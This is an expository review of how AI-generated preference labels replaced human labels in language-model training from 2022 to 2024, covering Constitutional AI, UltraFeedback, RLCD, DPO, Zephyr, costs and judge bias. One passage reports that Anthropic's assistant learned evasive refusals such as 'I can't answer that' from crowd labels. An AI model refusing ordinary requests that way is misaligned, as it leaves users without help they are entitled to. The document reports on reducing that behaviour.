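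GPT-4 then judged the results on AlpacaEval. Training on GPT-4's labels improved most models by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5, although the seven-billion-parameter Llama model gained much less. But models that only imitated GPT-4 did as well or better in every case. When GPT-4 provided both the demonstrations and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

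Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 possible responses, ranked from worst to best. A strong teacher's responses cluster around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. One copy of the student imitates 500,000 of the teacher's responses. Another learns from 500,000 comparisons between pairs of its own responses, all labelled correctly. The second copy improves but still does worse than the first, because the student almost never produces a response good enough to learn from, however accurate the labels are.

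The toy problem is simpler than the main experiment, where one response in each pair came from the teacher. The base model also seems to limit what it can learn from labels, since win rates depended far more on the choice of base model than on the source of the responses. Training Mistral on comparisons built from Llama's responses instead of its own lowered its win rate only from 71.1% to 68.5%. Llama reached 45.0% on its own data and 47.6% on Mistral's.

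No people evaluated these models. GPT-4 and Claude judged the models they had helped to train. This should favour training on their labels, which steers a model toward the same preferences the test measures, so the success of imitation is more striking. But a judge may also favour text in its own style, and imitating GPT-4 teaches that style. Without human ratings, it is unclear how much of imitation's success readers would have noticed.

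A stronger teacher also cannot explain all of Google's results. In the experiment where the small model scored its own helpful replies, the training used no stronger model, and human evaluators still saw an improvement. Sharma and colleagues claim only that replacing people with a language model in RLHF may not make full use of the model.

They also warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, and hired writers may lack the knowledge or motivation to write well. This is a good reason to collect preference labels from humans but a weaker one to collect them from AI, because a model such as GPT-4 can write a good answer about as easily as it can compare two. Developers who asked strong models for comparisons in 2023 may partly have been following a procedure designed around human limitations.

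### Mixing human and AI labels

Developers can also combine AI and human labels, but Lee and colleagues found no benefit from this on summaries. A model trained on both kinds beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone, and evaluators liked the two models equally well. The researchers suggested that other combinations might work better, such as training on AI labels first and then refining the model on human labels.

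*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains why adding a few human labels does not generally correct a biased judge. Suppose people prefer the longer of two responses 40% of the time and an AI judge prefers it 60% of the time. If a developer combines 10,000 AI labels with 500 human ones, the longer response wins in 59% of the data, because the human labels are too few to offset the judge's bias.

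Their remedy uses the human labels to measure the judge's error. The judge also labels the 500 pairs that people have labelled, and the difference between the two sets of labels provides an estimate of its bias, 20 percentage points in this example. Subtracting that from the judge's 60% gives the right answer. The method applies the same correction to the quantity that DPO minimizes:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{AI}} \ell_i(\hat{z}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{human}} w_i\left[\ell_i(\hat{z}_i) - \ell_i(z_i)\right]$$

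Here $\ell_i$ is the training loss on pair $i$, which grows as the model favours the response the label marks as worse. The judge's label is $\hat{z}_i$ and the human label is $z_i$, and there are $N$ pairs with only AI labels and $n$ with human labels. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for when a different model wrote the human-labelled responses. The first term is ordinary training on AI labels, and the second removes the estimated effect of the judge's bias.

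Xia and colleagues report results on sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue that are close to those from training entirely on human labels. The correction treats human labels as the truth, so it would reproduce human mistakes that the judge does not make. If crowd workers overlook a factual error that the judge notices, the method would treat the judge's more accurate label as bias.

Another approach focuses human effort where the judge is most likely to be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this in four steps.

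1. A language model labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. For each pair, they calculate how much higher the reward model scores the chosen response than the rejected one. A negative margin means that the label conflicts with the general pattern the reward model has learned.
3. They reverse the labels with the most negative margins automatically, and people label the pairs just above them. If margins above 2 mark the labels that seem safe, for example, the researchers reverse those below −2, and human labelling starts from there.
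4. They train a new reward model on the corrected labels and the apparently safe ones, and repeat the process.

On Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, the paper reports that this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting data outperformed those trained on human labels alone. Xu and colleagues credit the careful selection of data, which may remove some inconsistency from ordinary human labels.

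The method handles scattered mistakes better than a consistent bias. If the judge always favours longer responses, the reward model learns to do the same and gives the affected pairs large positive margins, so they look safe and people rarely check them. The researchers ask people to check a few apparently safe labels at the start, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data. This check could reveal that the judge had misunderstood the task, but it would probably miss a mild preference for length.

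People also disagree about what they want. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) chooses which comparisons to send to people by estimating how much their labels would improve the model for users with different preferences. The judge's probabilities fill in the remaining labels, and DPO trains the model on both. The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), who built reward models from human and AI annotations, found the same disagreement in their data. Even trained annotators often could not say with confidence which response was better. When the developers mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn irrelevant features such as text formatting. Writing down the relevant preference for each pair in advance reduced these conflicts and improved the language model's labels.

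## Which groups adopted AI preference labels, and the reasons they gave

Experiments can show how well AI labels work, but the best evidence of why groups used them is what researchers wrote at the time about where their labels came from, why they trusted them and why they did not ask people. Their explanations, in papers from December 2022 to January 2024, differ considerably, partly because some groups produced labels without any judge.

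### A written constitution

The "constitution" in Constitutional AI is a short list of written principles, which Anthropic used in two ways. The first was to produce example responses. Bai and colleagues took an assistant that already followed instructions and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. When the assistant suggested an app, they asked it to criticize and rewrite its response, and the new version called the hacking an invasion of privacy. They then trained a new model to imitate such revisions.

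The second use was to produce preference labels.

1. The new model writes two responses to a harmful prompt.
2. The researchers turn the responses into a multiple-choice question, with options A and B, and add one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. Another language model answers the question. The label records the probabilities it gives to A and B.
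4. A reward model learns from these labels together with human labels for helpfulness.

The training data contained 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness, so a model supplied about 57% of the labels.

In one version of Anthropic's method, the labelling model reasoned step by step before it answered. It then nearly always gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better results when they limited every probability to between 40% and 60%, which preserved the model's choice of the better response but removed most of its confidence. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% implies a gap of 4.6 points between the two responses' scores, while a label of 60% implies a gap of 0.4.

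Bai and colleagues list four motives. They wanted to learn how AI systems could help people supervise other AI, to state the training goals in a form anyone could read, to change those goals without collecting new labels, and to stop their assistant from being evasive. Crowd workers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that" in their labels, so the assistant had learned to give them, sometimes for the rest of a conversation.

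The workers had followed Anthropic's instruction to choose the more harmless response. For its new evaluations, Anthropic told workers to prefer a response that explained its objection when both were equally harmless. Collecting new training labels under the same instruction would have meant repeating tens of thousands of comparisons, whereas with a model as the labeller, Anthropic only had to rewrite the principles.

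The new instruction also gave the AI labels an advantage in the evaluation. Workers now penalized evasiveness, but the assistant trained on human harmlessness labels had learned from workers who rewarded it.

### GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback

In October 2023, Cui, Yuan and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University, posted *UltraFeedback*, a paper describing a large public dataset that they had labelled with GPT-4.

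1. The researchers collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets.
2. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each instruction. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. To vary the responses further, each model also received a principle to follow, for example about honesty.
3. GPT-4 read the four responses together and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The prompt described what each score meant.
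4. A response's average over the four qualities determined its rank.

The four responses to each instruction make six pairs, so 383,802 comparisons are possible. The dataset has about 340,000, and ties presumably account for most of the difference.

Unlike a simple choice, ratings also show how much better one response is. Cui and colleagues used this when they trained their reward model, which minimizes

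$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $m$ is the difference between their ratings, scaled to at most 1. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response one point higher. The formula then gives a 73% probability that the label is right if $m = 0$, but only 50% if $m = 1$, so training with the larger margin keeps pushing the two scores apart.

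Cui and colleagues said they used GPT-4 because preference data was scarce. Leading companies rarely released their preference labels, and the public datasets were small, covered a single task or recorded only coarse judgments. They wrote that this was why few open-source projects used RLHF.

They also checked GPT-4 against people on 100 random pairs from the dataset and found 74.2% agreement, compared with the rate of about 70% they cite between qualified human annotators. The margin of error is nearly nine percentage points, and the responses often came from models of very different strength, which makes agreement easier. GPT-4 had already labelled these pairs, so the check could have reassured the researchers but probably wasn't why they chose GPT-4.

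A larger test used human choices from four older datasets. A reward model trained only on GPT-4's ratings matched the human choice 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 59.3% for the best open reward model with results on all four datasets. GPT-4's ratings therefore partly reflected human preferences, even if the 100-pair check could not establish human parity.

### Labels without a judge

Some groups assigned labels without judging the responses. In July 2023, *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method in which the prompt determines the label.

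They wanted to solve a problem with pairs of similar quality. When one model writes two responses to the same prompt, they are often about equally good or bad, and a reward model trained on many labels for such pairs learns mostly noise. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone, and both responses help the user do it. A judge based on the open model LLaMA-7B still gave one of them a 58% probability of being better.

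RLCD makes the two responses different from the start.

1. The researchers write two versions of a prompt that are almost identical. One asks for a harmless response, the other for a harmful one.
2. The same model answers both.
3. The response to the "harmless" prompt automatically counts as the preferred one.

A reward model and a chat model are then trained as usual. Yang and colleagues compared this method with Anthropic's, using LLaMA models as judges. They tested the resulting reward models on 2,000 human-labelled comparisons.

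| Source of the training labels | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B as judge | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| Contrasting prompts with LLaMA-7B | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA-30B as judge | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| Contrasting prompts with LLaMA-30B | 55.9% | 66.7% |

Reward models trained on either judge's labels did worse than chance on harmlessness. The judges were at a disadvantage in this comparison because their prompts contained no worked examples. According to Yang and colleagues, Anthropic had also found that judging harmlessness better than chance seemed to require such examples and a model with well over ten billion parameters.

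The researchers then had the LLaMA judges relabel the pairs from the contrasting prompts. Using the 7-billion-parameter judge made the final model much worse. GPT-4 preferred the version trained on the original, automatic labels 86% to 89% of the time on the main measure of each task. With the 30-billion-parameter judge, that figure fell to between 36% and 55%, so the judge's labels were about as useful as the automatic ones, and better for story outlines. A judge seems to need a certain level of capability before its labels are useful, but LLaMA-30B reached that level despite being far weaker than GPT-4.

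The automatic label can also be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that a model may misunderstand its instructions or happen to write a better response to the negative prompt. Its proposed method also has the model evaluate the responses.

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) appeared two months before RLCD and described another method with no judge. The method relies on the rule of thumb that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt will write better responses. The researchers, mostly at the South Korean company NAVER and the university KAIST, had five configurations of LLaMA answer 10,000 questions. They ranked the configurations in advance, from the 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written examples down to the 7-billion-parameter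 model with one.

This rule often fails for individual responses, so they filtered the pairs. They removed bad responses containing phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs in which the supposed winner was unusually short. They also trained a second reward model on 20,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website, and kept a comparison only if that model also scored the supposed winner higher. About 13,000 comparisons remained. The Stack Exchange pairs probably reflect users' votes, in which case the filter introduced some human preferences.

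Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid depending on human annotators or on proprietary models such as ChatGPT. Human raters preferred their final model to Alpaca, which was trained on the output of an OpenAI model, in 55% of comparisons.

### A model that judges itself

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024) uses the model being trained as its own judge. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, then scores them using a judging prompt. The scores become preference labels, and the model trains on them with DPO. The improved model then writes and scores the next set of responses.

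Unlike the others, this design was meant to get past a limit that human preferences may place on how good a trained model can become. Reward models normally learn from those preferences, but a model that gets better at judging as it gets better at answering could in principle pass the limit. The paper reports that both abilities improved over successive rounds, which it calls "a kind of virtuous circle", but says the gains would likely level off in practice.

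When a model scores its own responses, it may fail to detect its own errors. If it has learned a false statement, it may include that statement in a response and then give the response a high score. A separate judge might have learned the same false statement, but a model that judges itself always writes and scores from the same information.

### The record by date

Four more papers belong to this period. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF*, posted the first version of Google's comparison of human and AI labels in September, when it covered only summaries. They called the collection of good human labels a key bottleneck. In October, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, presented a small chat model from the H4 team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The same month, *CycleAlign* (2023) described how an open model could learn from repeated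 exchanges with a closed one, which would reduce the need for human annotation. (*SALMON* (2023), a self-alignment method with reward models that accept instructions, also appeared in October.)

| Date | Project | Source of the labels | Evidence of agreement with people | Main reason for not using people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Anthropic's own models with written principles | Measured on 438 comparisons | AI help with supervision, readable goals, faster changes, fewer evasions |
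| May 2023 | Kim and colleagues | Size and prompt of the model that wrote each response | No judge to test | Independence from annotators and proprietary models |
| July 2023 | Yang and colleagues | Prompt behind each response | No judge, but reward model tested on 2,000 human labels | Cost and time |
| September 2023 | Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 L | Measured at 78.0%, with other studies cited | Human labels as a bottleneck |
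| October 2023 | Cui and colleagues | GPT-4 | Other studies cited, then 74.2% on 100 pairs | Shortage of public preference data |
| October 2023 | Tunstall and colleagues | GPT-4, through UltraFeedback | Studies of GPT-4 as an evaluator cited | Cost |
| January 2024 | *Self-Rewarding Language Models* | The model in training | Reports better judging after each round | Limits of human preferences |

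AlpacaFarm is not in the table because its developers wanted to predict what human labels would do, not to replace them.

GPT-4 supplied the labels for only two of these seven projects, and both used the same set of ratings. UltraFeedback fits the threshold explanation best, because its developers chose a strong judge, cited studies of its reliability and compared it with people. Google's study also fits, although its judge was PaLM 2, because Lee and colleagues measured the judge's agreement before they used its labels for the whole dataset.

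In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues cited the accuracy of AI judges as a reason to use AI preference labels. But they started training on those labels before their judges had matched reward models trained on human labels, and before OpenAI released GPT-4.

The two methods without a judge are hard to reconcile with the threshold explanation, particularly because both groups found GPT-4 good enough to help evaluate models but designed their training labels so that they would not need it. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to score their finished model, which they said was not a rigorous evaluation but allowed a comparison at reasonable cost. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 GPT-4 verdicts for each pair of methods they compared.

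Such a table gives every paper equal weight, but a dataset that others can download matters more for the spread of AI labels than a method that only its inventors use. UltraFeedback became the basis for Zephyr within the same month, so GPT-4's labels count for more than two rows out of seven if papers are weighted by reuse. This is a fair defense of the threshold explanation, but it also means that much of the early adoption of GPT-4 labels depended on one group's decision to publish its data.

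### Reasons for wanting a substitute and reasons for trusting one

Most of the reasons in the table explain why a group wanted to avoid human labels, but not why it believed a substitute would work. Human labels had been slow and expensive for years, so those problems alone cannot explain why substitutes appeared in 2023. One possible explanation for the timing is that language models had become better judges.

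AI preference labels may also have spread because more groups needed labels. Kim and colleagues describe how Meta's release of LLaMA led to many open chat models, and Cui and colleagues wrote for an open-source community that had models to train but few preference labels. The shortage was new to such groups, even if human labels cost the same as before.

*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values*, a survey from August 2023, suggests that some researchers used AI feedback before a strong judge was available. It describes a method by Kwon and colleagues that prompted a model such as GPT-3 with a description of the desired behaviour and used its answers as rewards. In another project, Stable Alignment, a community of language models gave one another feedback. The survey lists lower labour costs and the avoidance of human bias as general advantages of such feedback.

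The claim that AI labels avoid human bias is doubtful when the judge is a model like GPT-4, because OpenAI had trained it on human feedback. Anthropic also started with an assistant that had learned from human labels for helpfulness. Kim and colleagues came closer to avoiding human input by using plain LLaMA models that had not been trained on human feedback, but their prompts still included conversations that people had written.

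The groups also disagreed about what AI labels were good for. Anthropic trusted a model to judge harmlessness but relied on people to judge helpfulness. Ten months later, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge helpfulness and related qualities, and deliberately added no instructions about safety. Tunstall and colleagues left safety to future work. The later groups adopted the general idea of AI feedback and applied it where they lacked data. If they had simply copied Anthropic's method, they would probably have started with harmlessness.

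### What the citations show

The papers' references roughly show where each group got its ideas. Lee and colleagues credit Bai and colleagues as the first to train a reward model on AI preferences for use in reinforcement learning, but note that the Anthropic paper had not directly compared AI labels with human ones, as their own study did. Yang and colleagues reimplemented Anthropic's method as their main point of comparison, used its judging instructions word for word, and wrote 16 pairs of prompts to resemble its 16 principles. *CycleAlign* also lists Constitutional AI in its references.

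This supports the new-idea explanation, at least for these groups. The first of these successors appeared only seven months after Anthropic's paper, which is not long for a research project. But the idea had other sources too, since Kim and colleagues took their ranking rule from a 2021 Anthropic study, which had found that people tended to prefer responses from larger models with longer prompts.

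Lee and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, one by Gilardi and colleagues and one by Ding and colleagues, to support the claim that language models agree well with people. Gilardi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with crowd workers at classifying texts such as tweets, a task with fairly definite answers. Choosing the better of two summaries is a different task, so the 78.0% agreement that Lee and colleagues measured themselves is much better evidence.

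Cui and colleagues cite papers by Bai, Dubois, Lee, Zheng and their respective colleagues for the view that GPT-4 gives careful judgments. Two of these papers did not test GPT-4 as a judge of preferences, because Bai and colleagues published before its release and Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4, but for evaluating models that often differed widely in quality. Only Dubois and colleagues trained models on GPT-4's labels and compared them with models trained on human labels, and they found that the human labels worked better.

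The published evidence was therefore weaker than it looks from the list of citations. Confidence in GPT-4 as a labeller seems to have come partly from studies of other models and other uses. The researchers may still have had good reason to trust GPT-4, since people who had read many of its verdicts may have formed a reasonable opinion that no study had yet confirmed.

### Motives and attempts that left no trace

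A paper's introduction is also an imperfect record of why a group used AI labels. Researchers write it after finishing the work, for readers who expect a problem and a solution. They could give the expense of human labels as a reason in almost any paper on the subject, even if they used GPT-4 mainly because other groups did. They may also have added a citation to an agreement study later to satisfy reviewers.

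Published papers also overrepresent universities and open projects. Cui and colleagues note that leading companies seldom released their preference data or reward models. Anthropic and Google published their experiments, but the record would omit any company that replaced part of its human labelling in 2023 without publishing. This could distort the evidence on when groups adopted AI labels as well as why, because a company with its own strong model could have started earlier than groups that depended on a public interface.

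The published cases also leave out failed attempts. A group that tried a weak judge, got a worse model and returned to human labels had little to publish. The below-chance results for LLaMA judges are known only because Yang and colleagues had a better method to compare them with. If many groups gave up on weak judges and fewer gave up on GPT-4, the threshold explanation would be stronger than the published cases suggest.

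At least one large company, Meta, kept using human labels. Tunstall and colleagues mention its Llama 2 chat models, released in July 2023, as an example of careful human feedback at enormous cost. Meta could afford human labels, so its decision fits the price-and-access explanation, but the decision would also make sense if Meta did not yet trust AI labels.

### Hugging Face's H4 team

The H4 team published its doubts about model judges before it trained on their labels. Its cautious study of GPT-4 as a judge, *Can Foundation Models Label Data Like Humans?*, by Rajani, Lambert and colleagues, came out in June 2023. Four of the study's seven authors, including Rajani and Lambert, also co-wrote *Zephyr* four months later.

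Zephyr's developers used existing ratings from UltraFeedback instead of collecting their own labels. They started with Mistral 7B, an open model by the French company Mistral, and trained it to imitate conversations that GPT-3.5 had generated. UltraFeedback had four rated responses to each instruction. The developers marked the one with the highest average rating as preferred and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They didn't always reject the worst response because they wanted more varied and more difficult comparisons. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

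Tunstall and colleagues list their use of GPT-4 as an evaluator first among their limitations. They say it is "known to be biased" towards models trained on its output and towards long but possibly incorrect responses, but they do not discuss how the same biases might affect the labels. They credit UltraFeedback for the method of collecting AI feedback and cite Zheng and colleagues for GPT-4's use in benchmarks. They cite neither the team's June study nor Constitutional AI.

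The measured improvement depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored both of the chat benchmarks and which Zephyr's developers had warned about as a judge. Preference training raised the model's MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00, and the final version reached 7.34. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which is ten times larger and was trained with human feedback, scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, the same training step raised the win rate only from 85.7% to 86.1%, well within the margin of error. Zephyr also did better than other chat models of its size on four multiple-choice tests that need no judge, but these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the preference labels.

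The team may have changed its mind. Between June and October, Zheng and colleagues published their agreement figures, and Lee and colleagues at Google reported that AI labels worked as well as human ones for summaries. But *Zephyr* does not cite the Google study and still describes GPT-4's biases as a known problem.

More likely, they had come to see the biases as acceptable for this purpose. They describe their method as distillation, which means training a small "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger "teacher". The teacher only has to recognize responses better than those the student would otherwise produce, even if it judges less well than a person. GPT-4 could plausibly do that for a model with seven billion parameters. By October, GPT-4's judgments were also available as a public dataset, while the team described human feedback at scale as enormously expensive.

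## Price, access and simpler training as other explanations

By December 2022, Anthropic had the large language model, example responses, judge and reinforcement learning engineers it needed to train on AI preference labels. A typical university group had almost none of these. By July 2023, it could get most of them cheaply and do without the rest. This might explain why AI labels spread, even if judges had not become more reliable.

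### What small groups gained between February and July 2023

RLHF starts from a pretrained model and then takes four steps: collecting example responses, collecting preference labels, training a reward model and running reinforcement learning. Each change in the table made at least one of these steps easier for groups with little money.

| Date in 2023 | Change | What it gave a small group |
|---|---|---|
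| 24 February | Meta releases LLaMA | A pretrained model to start from |
| 1 March | OpenAI opens ChatGPT's programming interface | Very cheap labels (step 2) |
| By the end of March | Stanford publishes Alpaca | A cheap way to get example responses (step 1) |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, with a waitlist for developers | Better labels for those with access (step 2) |
| May | Stanford researchers publish DPO | A replacement for steps 3 and 4 |
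| 6 July | OpenAI opens GPT-4's interface to paying developers | Better labels without an invitation (step 2) |

Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the model as a way for researchers without much computing infrastructure to study large language models. Meta gave out the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, case by case under a non-commercial licence. Outsiders could already pay to use OpenAI's models, but now they had a strong model they could retrain themselves.

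In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues named two obstacles to training a good assistant on an academic budget, getting a strong base model and getting good training data. LLaMA provided the base model. For the data, the team gave text-davinci-003 175 examples written by people and had it generate 52,000 more instructions with responses. The data cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. Five students on the team then compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89.

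Alpaca shows that one group had replaced human-written training data with a model's output to save money months before Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-4's judgments agreed with people's. It is not evidence about models as judges, because text-davinci-003 only wrote example responses for Alpaca and did not choose between them.

Access to GPT-4 came gradually. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, developers had to join a waitlist, while researchers studying AI alignment or the effects of AI on society could apply for subsidized access. On 13 June, OpenAI promised in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) to invite many more people from the list. The API fully opened on 6 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023). But according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, only developers who had already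 paid for the service got access immediately, and new ones had to wait until later that month.

G-Eval, Vicuna and AlpacaFarm all used GPT-4 before July, despite the waitlist. The usage limit also mattered little once a group had access. OpenAI's default limit of 40,000 tokens a minute allowed about 45 verdicts a minute with a prompt as long as Google's for Reddit summaries. At that rate, labelling 340,000 comparisons, about the number in UltraFeedback, would take a little over five days.

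### How DPO turned labels into the main thing a group lacked

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes RLHF as complex and often unstable. Its method, DPO, trains a model directly on the preference labels in a single stage, with the same goal of achieving high reward without drifting far from the starting model.

For any reward function, mathematicians can write down the ideal chat model exactly. It is the starting model with each response's probability raised or lowered according to its reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around to calculate the reward from the probabilities. A response's reward depends on how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model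 uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels out. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta(g_w - g_l)}\right), \quad \text{where } g = \ln\frac{\text{probability now}}{\text{probability at the start}}$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the values of $g$ for the preferred and rejected responses. Each compares the probability the model in training gives a response with the probability the starting model gave it. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the label's probability under the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\beta g$ as a response's score. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The total loss is the average over all labelled pairs.

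At the start of training the two models are identical, so the formula gives each label a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the label's probability rises to 53.5% and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly influence each update more. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

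In tests on models with up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of a text better than standard RLHF and did as well or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

DPO's formula needs only prompts, pairs of responses and labels. A group using RLHF could also take its labels from an existing dataset, but it still had to get reinforcement learning to work. With DPO, a group with a base model and a preference dataset had nearly everything it needed, so each published dataset became useful to many more people.

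In the basic procedure, the starting model writes the pairs of responses. Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice people would rather reuse public preference datasets than generate responses and collect new labels. If another model wrote the responses, they recommend first training the starting model to imitate the preferred ones, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the data. Groups with quite different models can then use the same dataset. Zephyr, for example, was trained on UltraFeedback.

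DPO does not favour AI labels in particular. Rafailov and colleagues write mostly about human preferences, and the method works equally well with the human labels that OpenAI and Anthropic had released. DPO did raise demand for large public datasets, and model judges could meet it because a university group could afford to label hundreds of thousands of pairs with one. But training on AI labels did not require DPO. Bai, Kim, Yang, Lee and their respective colleagues all trained separate reward models, and among the early projects only Zephyr and *Self-Rewarding Language Models* relied on DPO.

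### What a thousand labels cost

The documentation of *AlpacaEval* gives the price and time for 1,000 labels from each source.

| Rater | Price per 1,000 labels | Time per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | $300.00 | 10 hours |
| GPT-4 | $13.60 | 24 minutes |
| text-davinci-003 | $8.70 | 2 minutes |
| Claude | $3.30 | 3 minutes |
| ChatGPT | $0.80 | 5 minutes |

Lee and colleagues at Google also estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human labels. Prompts for labelling Reddit summaries averaged 830 tokens, and the judge's explanations averaged 61. At GPT-4's list prices, judging a pair in both orders would have cost about $0.06, although the study used PaLM 2 to produce its labels. Google's own annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, or $0.67 for a post with two summaries. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting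 up the judge.

These prices explain why a group would want to replace human labels, but they don't explain the timing very well. At the price in the table, text-davinci-003 was already 34 times cheaper than crowd workers, and OpenAI had released it in November 2022. The large price cut of 2023 came with ChatGPT's API. In his blog post *OpenAI*, Simon Willison put its price at a tenth of text-davinci-003's. GPT-4 was more expensive than either.

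Labeling costs for a large dataset also suggest that price mattered more in choosing GPT-4 over crowd workers than in choosing between GPT-4 and ChatGPT. At *AlpacaEval*'s prices, 340,000 comparisons would cost $102,000 from crowd workers, about $4,600 from GPT-4 and about $270 from ChatGPT. (UltraFeedback's actual bill would have been different, because GPT-4 rated four responses at a time.) Replacing people with GPT-4 saves about $97,000, which most university groups could not have spent. Replacing GPT-4 with ChatGPT saves only about $4,300 more, which a group might pay for better labels.

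### Why the cheapest labels were not the best buy

A simple calculation seems to favour the cheaper judge anyway. Suppose one response is better and each label independently identifies it with probability $p$. Among $n$ labels, the correct ones lead by $n(2p - 1)$ on average, and chance shifts this lead by about $\sqrt{n}$. The number of labels needed to be confident of the result is therefore proportional to $1/(2p-1)^2$, so each label carries information in proportion to $(2p-1)^2$.

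On *AlpacaEval*, the probability $p$ that a crowd worker's label is correct is 0.657, so $(2p-1)^2$ is 0.099. For GPT-4, $p$ is 0.692 and $(2p-1)^2$ is 0.147, so 669 GPT-4 labels are as informative as 1,000 human labels. "Correct" here means only that the label matches the majority of the crowd.

| Rater | $p$ | Labels worth 1,000 human labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | 0.657 | 1,000 | $300.00 |
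| text-davinci-003 | 0.641 | 1,240 | $10.80 |
| GPT-4 | 0.692 | 669 | $9.10 |
| ChatGPT | 0.573 | 4,625 | $3.70 |
| Claude | 0.653 | 1,053 | $3.50 |
| Rule that picks the longer response | 0.622 | 1,656 | $0.00 |

This calculation is a poor guide to which labels to buy. It favors ChatGPT over GPT-4, at less than half the cost, although ChatGPT does only slightly better than a coin toss. It also favors the rule in the last row, picking the longer response, over any paid label because the rule is free, even though a million labels made that way would only teach a model to write longer responses.

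The calculation fails because it assumes that errors are independent, but a judge repeats its errors. A ChatGPT verdict matched the majority of three other ChatGPT verdicts on the same comparison 66% of the time, but matched the crowd's majority 57% of the time. For GPT-4 the figures were 85% and 69%. If the judges shared the crowd's preferences and erred only at random, each judge's two figures would be about the same, so both judges' preferences must have differed systematically from the crowd's.

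*AlpacaEval*'s bias figures roughly measure how many of these disagreements remain when a developer pays for more verdicts. The majority of four ChatGPT verdicts contradicted the crowd's majority on 39.4% of comparisons, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. If those disagreements remained however many verdicts the developer bought, ChatGPT would match the crowd on only 60.6% of comparisons, which is less often than a single GPT-4 verdict does.

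According to the documentation, these figures probably overstate the permanent bias, because four verdicts are too few to average out all the randomness. That matters more for ChatGPT, whose verdicts on the same comparison vary more. If each judge were equally inconsistent on every comparison, its published agreement and variance would imply a permanent disagreement of about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for GPT-4. Averaging more ChatGPT verdicts could then raise agreement to at most about 65%, which is still below the agreement of a single GPT-4 verdict.

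Lee and colleagues at Google directly tested whether buying more verdicts improves agreement with people. They had PaLM 2 write 16 explanations for each pair of summaries and averaged the resulting preferences. Agreement fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. The randomness may have made the explanations worse, so the drop doesn't show that averaging does harm. In a cleaner comparison, with the same amount of randomness, using 16 explanations instead of 4 changed agreement by at most 0.4 percentage points.

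A developer could spend the money on judging new pairs of responses instead of judging the same pair repeatedly. This works better if the judge's consistent disagreements with the crowd are unrelated from one pair to the next, which would help explain how Google's weakest labeller could still improve a model. It does not help if the judge generally prefers longer responses or a confident tone.

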